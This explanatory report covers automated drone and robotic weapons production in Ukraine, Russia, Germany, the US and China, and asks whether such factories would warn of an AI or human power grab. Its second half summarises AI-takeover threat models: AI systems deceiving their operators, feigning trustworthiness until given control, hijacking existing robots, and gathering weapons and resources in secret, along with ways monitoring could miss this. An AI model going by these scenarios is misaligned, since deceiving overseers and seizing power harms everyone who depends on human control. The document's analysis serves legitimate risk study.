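# Automated factories making robotic weapons: detecting them, attributing them and reading them as a warning

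## What automated weapons production is and how far it has come

Automated weapons production is the making of weapons in factories where machines do most of the physical work and software does much of the planning. It combines factories that need fewer workers with weapons that need fewer soldiers, two developments that began separately. Interest has risen with the war in Ukraine, where both armies use enormous numbers of small drones. A government, or a small group within one, that could make and use such weapons with few workers and soldiers could build an armed force without the cooperation of many other people. An AI system that had escaped human control could in principle do the same.

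A plant where a few dozen people make armed robots by the thousand could be a publicly acknowledged factory or part of a covert arms programme. An intelligence service that knew only the plant's staffing and output could not tell what it was for or who was behind it. RFE/RL's *Everyone Wants Ukraine's Drones* (2026) describes a visit to a publicly acknowledged plant, a warehouse near Munich where about sixty people aim to make 10,000 drones a year for Ukraine. The drones can carry water and bandages to the front or drop explosives. The German defence minister came to cut the ribbon at the plant.

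The decision to make weapons in such a plant could come from a state arming itself, or from a company working to a government's order or for a buyer it prefers not to name. It could also come from a rogue AI system, meaning one that is outside effective human control and pursues ends no responsible person authorised. Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system building weapons on its own initiative. These categories overlap, since states buy from companies and companies use AI systems to plan their work.

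An analyst has three jobs. Detection is finding that a production site or programme exists. Characterisation is working out what the site makes, how fast, and how much of the work people do. Attribution is establishing who made, ordered or controlled the weapons, and with what confidence. An analyst may succeed at one job without succeeding at the others. For example, a satellite photograph can show that a building exists but not what it is for, and analysts can sometimes trace a drone's wreckage to a maker whose factory nobody has located.

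### Automatic factories and autonomous weapons

People discussing robot armies often confuse the automation of the factory with the autonomy of the weapon. In an automatic factory, machines do nearly all the physical work and software does most of the planning. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. "Robotic weapon" is a broader term for any armed uncrewed machine, including one that a person steers the whole way. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) points out that robots need not involve AI, giving the example of surgical robots that a surgeon operates remotely.

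Weapons vary in how autonomous they are, and radio jamming is pushing makers to add more autonomy. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so makers can either connect the two by fibre-optic cable or give the drone software to carry on alone. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing contact, according to Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Russia's V2U, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds something to hit, identifies targets without an operator. But armies want complete reliability and AI does not yet provide it, according to a pseudonymous representative of the Ukrainian firm Ark Robotics in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped*.

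Either property can occur without the other. The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine, the FPV (first-person view) drone, has neither. Workers assemble this small aircraft at benches, and a pilot flies it into its target using video from its camera. The ground robots of the Ukrainian maker Rovertech also have neither property. According to dev.ua, a single person can assemble one from ready-made components, and operators control all of them remotely.

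Fury, a jet-powered combat drone from the American company Anduril, is built by hand but flies itself in formation with crewed fighters. It is an autonomous aircraft, but whether it is also an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person still approves each attack. The Linza, the drone from the warehouse near Munich, comes closest to the reverse case, a remotely controlled drone built on a robotic line. Its pilot uses a laptop and a joystick, and its makers intend to automate the assembly. An automatic factory that makes autonomous weapons causes the most alarm, but none of the plants that reporters have toured in Ukraine, Germany or Ohio comes close to being one.

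Factory automation affects how many people are needed to make the weapons and how quickly output can grow once recruitment is no longer the limit, while weapon autonomy affects how many people are needed to use them. Someone planning to seize power with hand-built autonomous drones would still need willing workers, and someone using robot-built, remotely controlled drones would still need willing pilots.

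### From parts to finished weapon

Drone production starts with the airframe. Machines cut, mould or print the pieces, and people join them. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes the FPV line of Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian company, where the first worker assembles the frame, the second mounts the motors and the third attaches the wiring. Workers build larger aircraft in a similar order. According to DroneXL (2026), Russian state television showed teenagers at the Alabuga plant in Tatarstan building airframes, applying composite coatings and installing electronics. They were making the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range, propeller-driven drone that explodes on arrival.

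Motor production depends more on machinery, much of which depends on China. Ukrainian motor makers such as Motor-G have improved quickly, the Kyiv Independent found, but they still import their magnets, testing devices and the advanced machines needed for mass production. China makes between 90 and 98 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity. Anduril buys a commercial business-jet engine rather than making the most demanding part itself. The company told Air & Space Forces Magazine that about 94 per cent of Fury's components are commercially available (*Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, 2026). Much of what looks like drone production is therefore final assembly of parts from a chain of civilian suppliers.

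Automatic equipment has placed electronic components on circuit boards for decades, but people still mount the boards, connect the cables and join other parts by hand. RFE/RL reporters saw workers doing this at metal tables in the warehouse near Munich. Giving this work to robots is difficult partly because training data is scarce. Language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, while the largest datasets for robot models hold about a million recorded task attempts, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The same review rates some of today's humanoid robots as ready for simple assembly and for inspection, so robots could take over some of this work.

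A computer can load software onto a finished drone in moments, but people decide what to load, and they do so often. Frontline Robotics, the Ukrainian partner in the German venture, makes up to 20 small design changes a month and overhauls its systems every half year, according to UNIAN's *Украинская компания Frontline Robotics меняет представления НАТО о производстве оружия*, a Russian-language summary of a Business Insider report. Soldiers send the company's engineers comments and video directly from the trenches.

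Drones and their explosive charges have separate supply lines. Russia plans 7.3 million FPV drones for 2026 and, as a separate item, 7.8 million "combat components" for drones of various types, according to Ukrainian military intelligence relayed by the army's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* (Censor.NET, May 2026). Crews often fit the charges to small drones only near the front, so a factory can complete everything but the warhead without having explosives on site.

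Testing uses both instruments and human judgement. The last three of the 22 workstations on the Fury line are only for testing. At Vyrii, a quality inspector at the end of each line examines every drone and returns faulty ones to the person who made the mistake, which also trains the assembler.

Delivery involves paperwork. Rovertech lists documentation among its production phases, and the German-Ukrainian venture needed an export licence from the Ukrainian authorities before its first drones left in March 2026. Robots are used in the final stage of delivery, and Syrskyi said that ground robots already handle more than 60 per cent of the transport of supplies to Ukrainian troops.

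### Output in Ukraine and Russia

Nearly all the figures for wartime production come from interested parties. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the Ukrainian total, which President Volodymyr Zelensky gave in remarks. The figure for FPV drones alone comes from Yegor Firsov, a serving soldier and former member of parliament, in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). InternetUA's *Дрони-перехоплювачі, мільйони FPV і математика війни* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of a television report, gives the output of Fire Point, which makes drones for strikes deep inside Russia. The figures for Russian long-range drones come from Ukrainian intelligence, as reported in UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026).

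| Product | Output in 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 10 million a year; target 20 million | Zelensky, July (Struck-Feshchenko) |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | 8–9 million planned for the year | Firsov (UA.News) |
| Ukraine, FP-1 and FP-2 long-range drones | about 6,000 a month | Fire Point, June (InternetUA) |
| Russia, FPV drones | 7.3 million planned for the year | Ukrainian intelligence, May |
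| Russia, Geran-2 | about 2,800 a month | Ukrainian intelligence, August (UNN) |
| Russia, jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 | about 3,000 a month | Ukrainian intelligence, August (UNN) |

The Ukrainian figures mix planned and actual output, but production is clearly growing. Vision of Humanity puts Ukraine's 2025 production at nearly five million drones. Deliveries to the defence ministry have since grown to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The headline refers to production, but the ministry counted drones it had ordered and received. Russia's monthly output of long-range drones rose only slightly, from about 5,500 in March to about 5,800 in August, so the surge in jet-powered models came mostly from switching capacity away from the older type.

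None of this shows how much of the work is automated, and visitors' accounts suggest that people do much of it by hand. Fox News' *A new kind of war* (2026) describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where people moved between tables of propellers and cable, and one technician built hundreds of components a day. Many Ukrainian assemblers started in makeshift home workshops that volunteers paid for, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. OSW adds that spreading production out this way lowers the risk of losing everything to a Russian air strike. Some makers have gone further and put small production lines into shipping containers.

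Vyrii's line shows how much hand assembly can produce. One person used to assemble four to six drones a day. The company then divided the job among nine people, and the line now finishes a drone every three minutes. That makes 160 in an eight-hour shift, or about 18 per person, so dividing the work was enough to raise each worker's output three- to fourfold. At that pace, with 250 shifts a year, some 2,200 people could do the final assembly of ten million small drones. The real Ukrainian workforce must be far larger, because many workshops are slower, bigger drones take longer, and the estimate leaves out parts, warheads and testing. Even so, the calculation shows that neither a steep rise in output nor a small workforce is good evidence that a factory is automated.

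Alabuga, by contrast, is very large and crowded. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Publishes Rare Footage of Tatarstan Drone Factory Employing Teens* (2025) describes a state television broadcast that credited the factory's output to "hundreds of machines and thousands of workers" and showed staff who were largely ninth-graders and trainees from a local technical college. Satellite images show enough finished housing for about 20,000 workers, according to analysts at CSIS Beyond Parallel (2026), a project of an American think tank. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) reports that the managers treat foreign labour as essential to expansion. Ukrainian intelligence has said that 12,000 North Koreans would join the workforce, a claim still unconfirmed when 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) examined it that December.

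Russia's labour minister expects the country to be short of 11 million workers by 2030, which gives it a very strong motive to automate. Yet it has recruited schoolchildren and built dormitories to staff drone assembly. This may partly reflect which machines Russia can buy in wartime, but it also suggests that drone assembly is not yet easy to automate.

### Anduril's plant in Ohio

Anduril plans to employ roughly 250 people at its Arsenal-1 plant, south of Columbus, Ohio, by the end of 2026 and more than 4,000 over the next decade, according to a Reuters report from the site, *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026). Yet Anduril, a Californian defence firm with roots in the technology industry and a business in autonomous systems, seemed as likely as any company to build an automatic weapons factory.

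Hiring has run ahead of that schedule. The plant had about 50 workers at the start of the year, according to the Dayton Daily News. It had about 140 in July, when Anduril showed off the first Ohio-built Fury (WVXU, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*, 2026), and passed 300 in October (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026).

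Anduril's Fury production line is simple. About 30 technicians, trained in California, started it in March, and Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes its 22 stations. Technicians assemble the structure at the first four, then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and avionics, which are harder and account for most of the quality problems. The landing gear, wings and engine follow. On a single shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five days, for an output of about 50 aircraft a year. Three shifts would raise that to 150. At first, the technicians follow one aircraft all the way through. As numbers grow, each will stay at one station and need to learn only two and a half days' worth of work, much as at Vyrii.

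The lack of robots is deliberate. John Malone, who runs Fury production, previously worked at Tesla. He says an attempt to automate everything there nearly made the Model 3 launch fail, and the company ended up building cars in a tent. He also argues that a giant robot for fitting wings would be very hard to change later. He plans to have people build the first aircraft and then see which tasks are worth automating, with painting, subassemblies and moving the aircraft between stations as likely candidates.

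Anduril is planning a $3.7 billion, "highly automated" operation for submarine components, according to American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026), so it has no general objection to automation. Its staffing forecast for Ohio is also partly a political promise. The company has committed to 4,008 jobs by 2035 (Plant Services, *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*), and the state is offering grants and a job-creation tax credit in return. The forecast is decent evidence of how many workers Anduril expects to need, but these incentives give it little reason to announce that it could manage with fewer.

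### Dark factories in China

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with the lights off because nobody works on the floor. The term is used most often about China, where the industrial robots themselves are well documented. Chinese factories installed 295,000 of them in 2024, roughly nine times as many as American factories, according to figures Vision of Humanity takes from Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google Cloud employee. Urbanski argues that armed and civilian robots draw on the same industrial base and share batteries, sensors and actuators (the motors and joints that make a robot move).

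A count of robots does not show how many people still work beside them, however, and the evidence for individual plants is thinner. The best-known example is a phone factory in Beijing that its owner, Xiaomi, has presented since 2024 as able to run around the clock without production workers. That claim comes from the company itself, about a plant it uses as a showpiece. Phones also suit full automation unusually well, because the design stays fixed for months, the parts are small and rigid, and the maker sells millions of identical copies. Outsiders learn about Chinese weapons plants largely from state media and company publicity, so whether any of them runs without production workers remains an open question.

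The plant near Munich shows that such publicity can overstate how automated a factory is. Scroll.media's *Our Drones Are Modern And Adaptive* reports that its owners announced it in December 2025 as Europe's first fully automated industrial line for Ukrainian drones. That same month a spokesperson told Rozouvan (2025), in *Quantum Systems and Frontline JV to produce 10,000 Zoom and Linza UAVs*, that workers would assemble the drones manually at first and that automation would come gradually. A few months later RFE/RL's reporters found people working ten to twelve hours a day, six days a week, and a plan to have 200 workers by the end of the year. "Fully automated" had described an intention, and without visitors an outside analyst would have had only the announcement as evidence.

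### Why people are still on the line

Weapons plants still depend on people. In Ukraine, this is mainly because designs change so quickly. Ukrainian officers say a leading design can be useless within four to eight weeks because the enemy has learned to counter it, and Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics describes automation as paying to freeze one version of a product. A worker can learn a new wiring layout in a morning, but a robotic line may have to stop for an expensive refit. Missile strikes are the other reason, because a company can rent a new room if it loses one full of workbenches but may have to stop production if it loses a large, irreplaceable machine.

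Both reasons are specific to a country under attack. A government stockpiling weapons in peacetime, with a settled design and a large order, would find automation much more attractive, as would anyone who wanted few witnesses. The engineering obstacles are real but shrinking, and Malone's list of tasks for future robots in Ohio is a modest indication of where automation might start. For now, though, anyone who wanted large numbers of armed robots, including an AI system acting alone, would have to recruit, house and pay a workforce, and buy motors, magnets and circuit boards from suppliers who keep records.

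## The view that robotic weapons factories would give useful warning

The hopeful view of automated weapons production is that outsiders could watch a build-up and would have some time to act on what they saw. An AI system, or a small group of people, that wanted to hold territory or do without human labour would need very large numbers of machines, and making them would take factories, raw materials and electricity. Factories grow more slowly than software and are harder to hide, even if replacing workers with robots would remove many of the people who might talk about what a factory makes.

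The parts of this argument come from different authors. Most of them were making another point, and some doubt the conclusion.

### Where the idea came from

The argument about motive is the oldest part of this view. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, added acquiring weapons to the list. They argue that an AI system whose goals covered the whole planet would have rivals, including its own developers, governments and other AI systems, and would seek weapons to defeat them or at least bargain with them. In their view, a benevolent system would have the same reason to arm itself, because it could not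 protect people from other AI systems without the power to overrule those systems.

In their account, how much of this would involve factories depends on how fast the system improves itself. A system that got far ahead of everyone might win with small, subtle tools, while one that improved slowly would face rivals of similar strength and need more destructive hardware. They also expect an AI system that works with a country's armed forces to beat one that has to fight its own creators, and they include weapons manufacturing among the jobs of a future military AI. If they are right, the factories would probably belong to a defence ministry and look like any other arms plant.

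Turchin and Denkenberger do not suggest watching factories, and their definition of militarisation is broad enough that it need not involve any. It covers anything that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation, including a computer virus. They also report the contrary opinion of Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who edited the book containing their chapter. He thinks an AI system would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because that would make it highly visible. He thinks it would more probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, perhaps a biological weapon.

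Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems that turned on people would be vulnerable for as long as they ran on a few clusters of servers, since people could attack the buildings or cut the power. They would therefore need what he called an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots, drones and other military equipment. Karnofsky was not confident that anyone would act in time. The headquarters would officially belong to human allies of the AI systems, so the authorities might not recognise it. He guessed that there would be some warning signs, but compared the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

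### Why it would take so many machines

The best argument that an AI system would need all this hardware is that it would have to maintain itself once people were gone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written about robotics for years. The chips that AI runs on wear out. To replace them without people, AI systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips, keep the power stations running and repair the robots doing this work. Cotra thinks AI would need to become self-sufficient before it could wipe out humanity. If it killed the people who maintain it any earlier, it would soon stop working.

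This applies only to an AI system that needs to survive. An AI system indifferent to its own future, or a human group intent on destruction, could do enormous harm without running any mines.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much human help such an economy would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people to help them. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions of people, because so many small jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI systems need a metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there to do the one per cent of the work that the robots cannot. On either estimate, an AI system would need millions of robots or people, and Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands.

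People who wanted to seize power would need far fewer machines, because they could leave the existing economy running and replace only soldiers and police. The quantities are still large. Turchin argues in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that a war for control of the whole world would require weapons that can reach everywhere and then police those places, and that only robots could do both. He calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could deliver. He also estimates that tens of billions of them might cost about $100 billion, which a superpower's military budget could cover. That assumes a price of little more than a dollar each, whereas the home-made drones that attacked a Russian base in Syria cost an estimated $200 each. Seizing a single capital would take far fewer than a billion drones, so the argument from quantity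 is much weaker for a coup than for world conquest.

### Why factories should grow more slowly than software

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how physical production might grow. It describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start after a similar one in which AI systems improve AI. AI systems can learn office work from the documents and recordings it leaves behind, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. Purely digital tasks also don't involve handling real objects, which is awkward, and the most important ones, such as AI research, cover a narrower range of skills than physical work does.

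They expect the physical loop to run more slowly once it starts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double. The speed of copying matters more than any of these rates. A company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow would need years to make millions of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

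People hoping for a warning are relying on the gap between the two loops, when AI systems could plan an army but not yet build one. The signs an observer might see during that gap depend on which of three stages production has reached.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Software might watch and listen to workers through phones they carry, and tell them how to work better. Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become roughly twice as productive, better management would raise firms' output about threefold, and perhaps twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over the office jobs. The estimate is loose, but Vyrii's gains from dividing up its assembly work show that reorganising people can raise output a great deal. An inspector counting robots could miss a very large increase in weapons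 production at this stage, although the plants would employ many people, any of whom might disclose it.

The case for watching is strongest at the next stage, fully autonomous robot factories. A whole set of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying, by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. At first, many of the robots might only help build more robots. All of this needs capital. Forethought cites official American figures showing that manufacturers use about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year. At that ratio, making $10 billion worth of weapons a year would need about $20 billion of buildings and equipment, spread along the chain from raw material to finished drone. Factories that ran all night could need less, perhaps half or a third as much, but somebody would still have to make, ship and power billions of dollars'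 worth of machinery.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Small things are faster to build than large ones. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals. Watching factories would be of little use by then, because the equipment could be tiny.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They tentatively expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first, which is slow compared with software but not slow compared with how governments move. They also acknowledge that AI systems might develop nanotechnology early and skip the conspicuous middle stage.

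Experience with real robots supports the idea that physical growth is slow. Lee visited the company Starship when its delivery robots, simple wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement, seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee blames the mundane problems of reliability, repair and thin profits. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten.

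The disagreement behind those dates matters more for warning than the dates do. Lee thinks that today's robots have inadequate bodies, with clumsy hands and parts that wear out too soon, while Cotra suspects that their main problem is inadequate brains. If Lee is right, somebody will have to design and build a new generation of machines before robots can replace people, and outsiders could watch that happen. If Cotra is right, a software update could suddenly make robots that people had already bought for ordinary reasons much more useful. The physical build-up would already have happened as normal commerce, and nobody would have had much reason for alarm.

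### Proposals to watch robot production

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is mainly about tracking AI chips, but a long appendix lists ways to monitor things other than AI. One is for countries to agree to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, as early warning of many types of automation. Governments would share normally private financial data in highly aggregated form, and inspectors would occasionally visit some sites. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as high and think governments could design it and put it in place in one to two years.

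They also propose inspecting military production plants to make sure nobody is developing particularly powerful new weapons. They rate this as high too, with a timescale of two to four years. They note that political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large barriers, and that inspectors may find it hard to look reliably for weapons nobody has invented yet.

These ratings are less encouraging than they sound. "High" means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. Every rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the rating for the military plant scheme depends on political will that they expect to be missing. They describe their assumptions as very optimistic and their estimates as quick and preliminary, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

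Neither scheme is well suited to an automatic factory that makes ordinary weapons in huge numbers. The robot monitoring targets the civilian economy, and Scher and Thiergart consider it easier than monitoring secret robotics programmes because civilian robots would be widespread. The military inspections target novel weapons of mass destruction. A plant making a million small drones of a familiar design could be missed by both. Extending the inspections to cover it would be simple in principle, since counting known weapons is easier than recognising unknown ones, but governments would have to open far more of their arms industry to foreign inspectors.

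They recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for hidden data centres, and this advice may be more useful here than either scheme. A state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 chips, which uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, but fewer than 20 plants make the advanced chips. By the same reasoning, a government worried about robot armies might do better to track motors and magnets than to look for suspicious buildings, if few enough suppliers make them.

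A rising count of robots would not mean much by itself, because companies would be automating in a peaceful world too. Stronger warning signs would be an owner buying far more robots than its sales could explain, or factories continuing to use their robots to build more robots that no customer had ordered. Monitors would need several years of ordinary figures to notice either sign, which is a good reason to begin collecting them before anyone is alarmed.

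### What would show the view wrong

The claim that power requires new machines would be disproved if an AI system, or people using one, forced a government to give in without them. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher interviewed by Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, expects an AI system that moved early to prefer methods that depend more on knowledge than equipment, such as hacking or designing a pathogen. Successful blackmail by either method would be strong evidence against relying on factories for warning.

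Shulman also describes a patient AI system that lets people build the robot army themselves, out of fear of rival countries, and then takes control of it. Turchin similarly expects a weaker AI system to take over existing military robots because it would have no time to build its own. In both cases the factories would be in full view, but with an innocent explanation. Counting them would not reveal that an AI system had secretly gained control of weapons already in service, or of the software that runs an arms plant. Shulman advises watching the software controls on AI systems, because he thinks people could lose control there long before any robot fired a shot.

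If a laboratory got microscopic or semi-biological machines to copy themselves and do useful construction work, that would be evidence that large factories are not needed. Cotra considers it plausible that such machines will arrive before a robot economy does.

The expectation of slow growth would be in doubt if a car maker switched a whole plant to making robots in a few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez that he expects superintelligent AI systems to convert car factories this way, much as governments converted civilian industry to arms production in wartime. He expects these systems to create a robot economy within months.

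The assumption that outsiders would notice is the easiest to test now, because it does not depend on any future technology. Intelligence services could work out how long each large drone plant they know about had been shipping weapons before they found it. A typical delay of a few weeks would support the hopeful view. If the delay is usually a year or more, an automated plant would probably stay hidden even longer, because it would have fewer workers who might reveal it.

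## The view that the warning would come late or not at all

Sceptics think outsiders could find every robotic weapons factory and still get little warning, for three independent reasons. A hostile AI system or government might take over robots that other people had already built. It might win through bribery, hacking or disease before it owned any robots. Or it might use arms plants that governments had built for their own reasons and that nobody had found suspicious.

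### Robots already in service

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make the fullest case that an attacker could hijack machines instead of building them. Under their definition, which includes self-driving cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoids, the world already has millions of robots. They warn that these could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

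The attack Vermeer and colleagues have in mind starts with a security flaw that many robots share. An attacker who found one could send malicious instructions to all of them at once. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would make it easier to break into the robots and would then direct each one to act in a way that suited its surroundings. They compare the result to an insider threat because the robots would already be inside homes, ports and offices. Monitoring factories would not reveal them there.

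They set out what different attackers might do with hijacked robots:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
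| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

Their main example of a catastrophe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports have a third of the country's container capacity. The robots are civilian, but the attackers would still have to obtain a large quantity of explosives, which might give the police some warning even if people watching robots had none.

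Vermeer and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave out robots that a hostile state builds for itself and uses in war, which limits what their paper can show about weapons factories. They describe a route to a robot army that a count of arms plants would miss, but do not consider whether such a count would reveal a state's own build-up. Their paper is also a threat assessment, based on reasoning about what future robots could do. The worst cases need machines that move freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI model. They point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

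The proposed safeguards form a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom, so that a malfunctioning robot goes somewhere harmless and waits. Security against tampering and hacking comes next. Law and regulation are at the top, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of features. One suggested ban would cover fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, which nearly describes an automated weapons factory.

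Another suggestion is for robots to accept new software only while docked at an authorised charging station, over a wired connection. This would make it much harder to reprogram a moving fleet by radio, but would do little against an attacker inside the manufacturer, because the malicious update would arrive through the authorised station like any other. Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese firms may come to supply many of America's robots. They also concede that regulators would struggle to inspect so many machines, and that most limits on what robots can do would have some economic cost. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that players in RAND's later crisis exercises on a related scenario wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised robots.

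The obvious reply is that hijacked robots would wear out. In his debate with Cotra, Lee describes a prototype humanoid that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. If the motor in a robot's elbow grinds down after a week, he says, the robot has to go back to the factory. Cotra and Lee were discussing whether such robots could earn more than they cost, but the problem would be worse in a war, because defenders could cut the power to charging points and stop shipments of parts. Hijacked robots might be enough for a raid, or for a coup that succeeded within days. Anyone who wanted to hold a country for months would need workshops and a supply of parts, and outsiders could look for those.

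That reply makes the factories relevant again, but only after the fighting has started. It also applies better to humanoids than to self-driving cars, which already have garages, chargers and mechanics. It weakens as robots become more reliable and more common.

### Taking power before owning factories

Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, which described a hidden "AI headquarters", begins with an estimate of how many copies of an AI system could be run. He assumed that training the first system with roughly human abilities would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running it would take about 10^14 operations a second. The computers used for training could then run it for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. The inputs are rough, but even a figure a hundred times smaller would give the system a workforce of millions without any robots.

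Karnofsky thinks these copies could make money by trading, find security holes in other people's computers, and recruit human helpers with promises, lies or threats. The copies might also deceive the company running them into thinking its servers were earning profits when they were doing something else. Very little of this would look like preparation for a war. Renting servers to trade shares, for example, is common.

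He does expect factories eventually, and some might employ people who didn't know the robots they were making contained a back door. Outsiders might notice AI systems gathering resources and seeking independence without knowing how large the threat was. By then the systems might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack them, as many small countries do today.

By 2025 Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he says that a hostile AI system's best plan might be to be helpful and honest, give nobody cause for suspicion, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. There would be no bad behaviour to detect, in a factory or anywhere else. Almost no observation could count against this argument, because a patient, hostile AI system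 would look the same as a trustworthy one for years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic than Karnofsky. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a companion website that answers readers' questions. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* they argue that an AI system with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do, and could pay, trick or blackmail people into doing the rest. They note that crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might need only a couple of helpers with access to a biology laboratory.

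Their real examples are milder. Users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that had flattered them, and a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Both cases are evidence that software can get crowds to act without any intent to do so. A plot would require getting people to do something dangerous and keep it secret, which neither case involved.

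"Superintelligences don't give warning shots," Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* They argue that a system capable of winning would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people a chance to stop it. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the answer was to build better AI for defence.

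The book's fictional takeover does include factories, however. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). An AI system called Sable steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and finds human helpers, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. It then uses these resources to build automated robotics factories and bioweapon laboratories. Sable needs people to maintain its data centres, so it does not kill everyone at once. It releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and they spread AI through the economy to replace lost workers. Sable stops needing people once it has enough factories and robots, or once it invents nanotechnology.

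An inspector in that world would see automated factories everywhere and know a good reason for all of them. Alexander finds the story too dramatic because it depends on a new technique that makes one AI system dangerous almost overnight, whereas he expects many competing systems to improve over several years. If he is right, preparations would have more time to become visible, although he also expects people to hand over the economy even without a plague.

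### How far dependence on people helps

An AI system without its own industry depends on people, as Sable does. Cotra guesses it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Lee adds that much of what these people know is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

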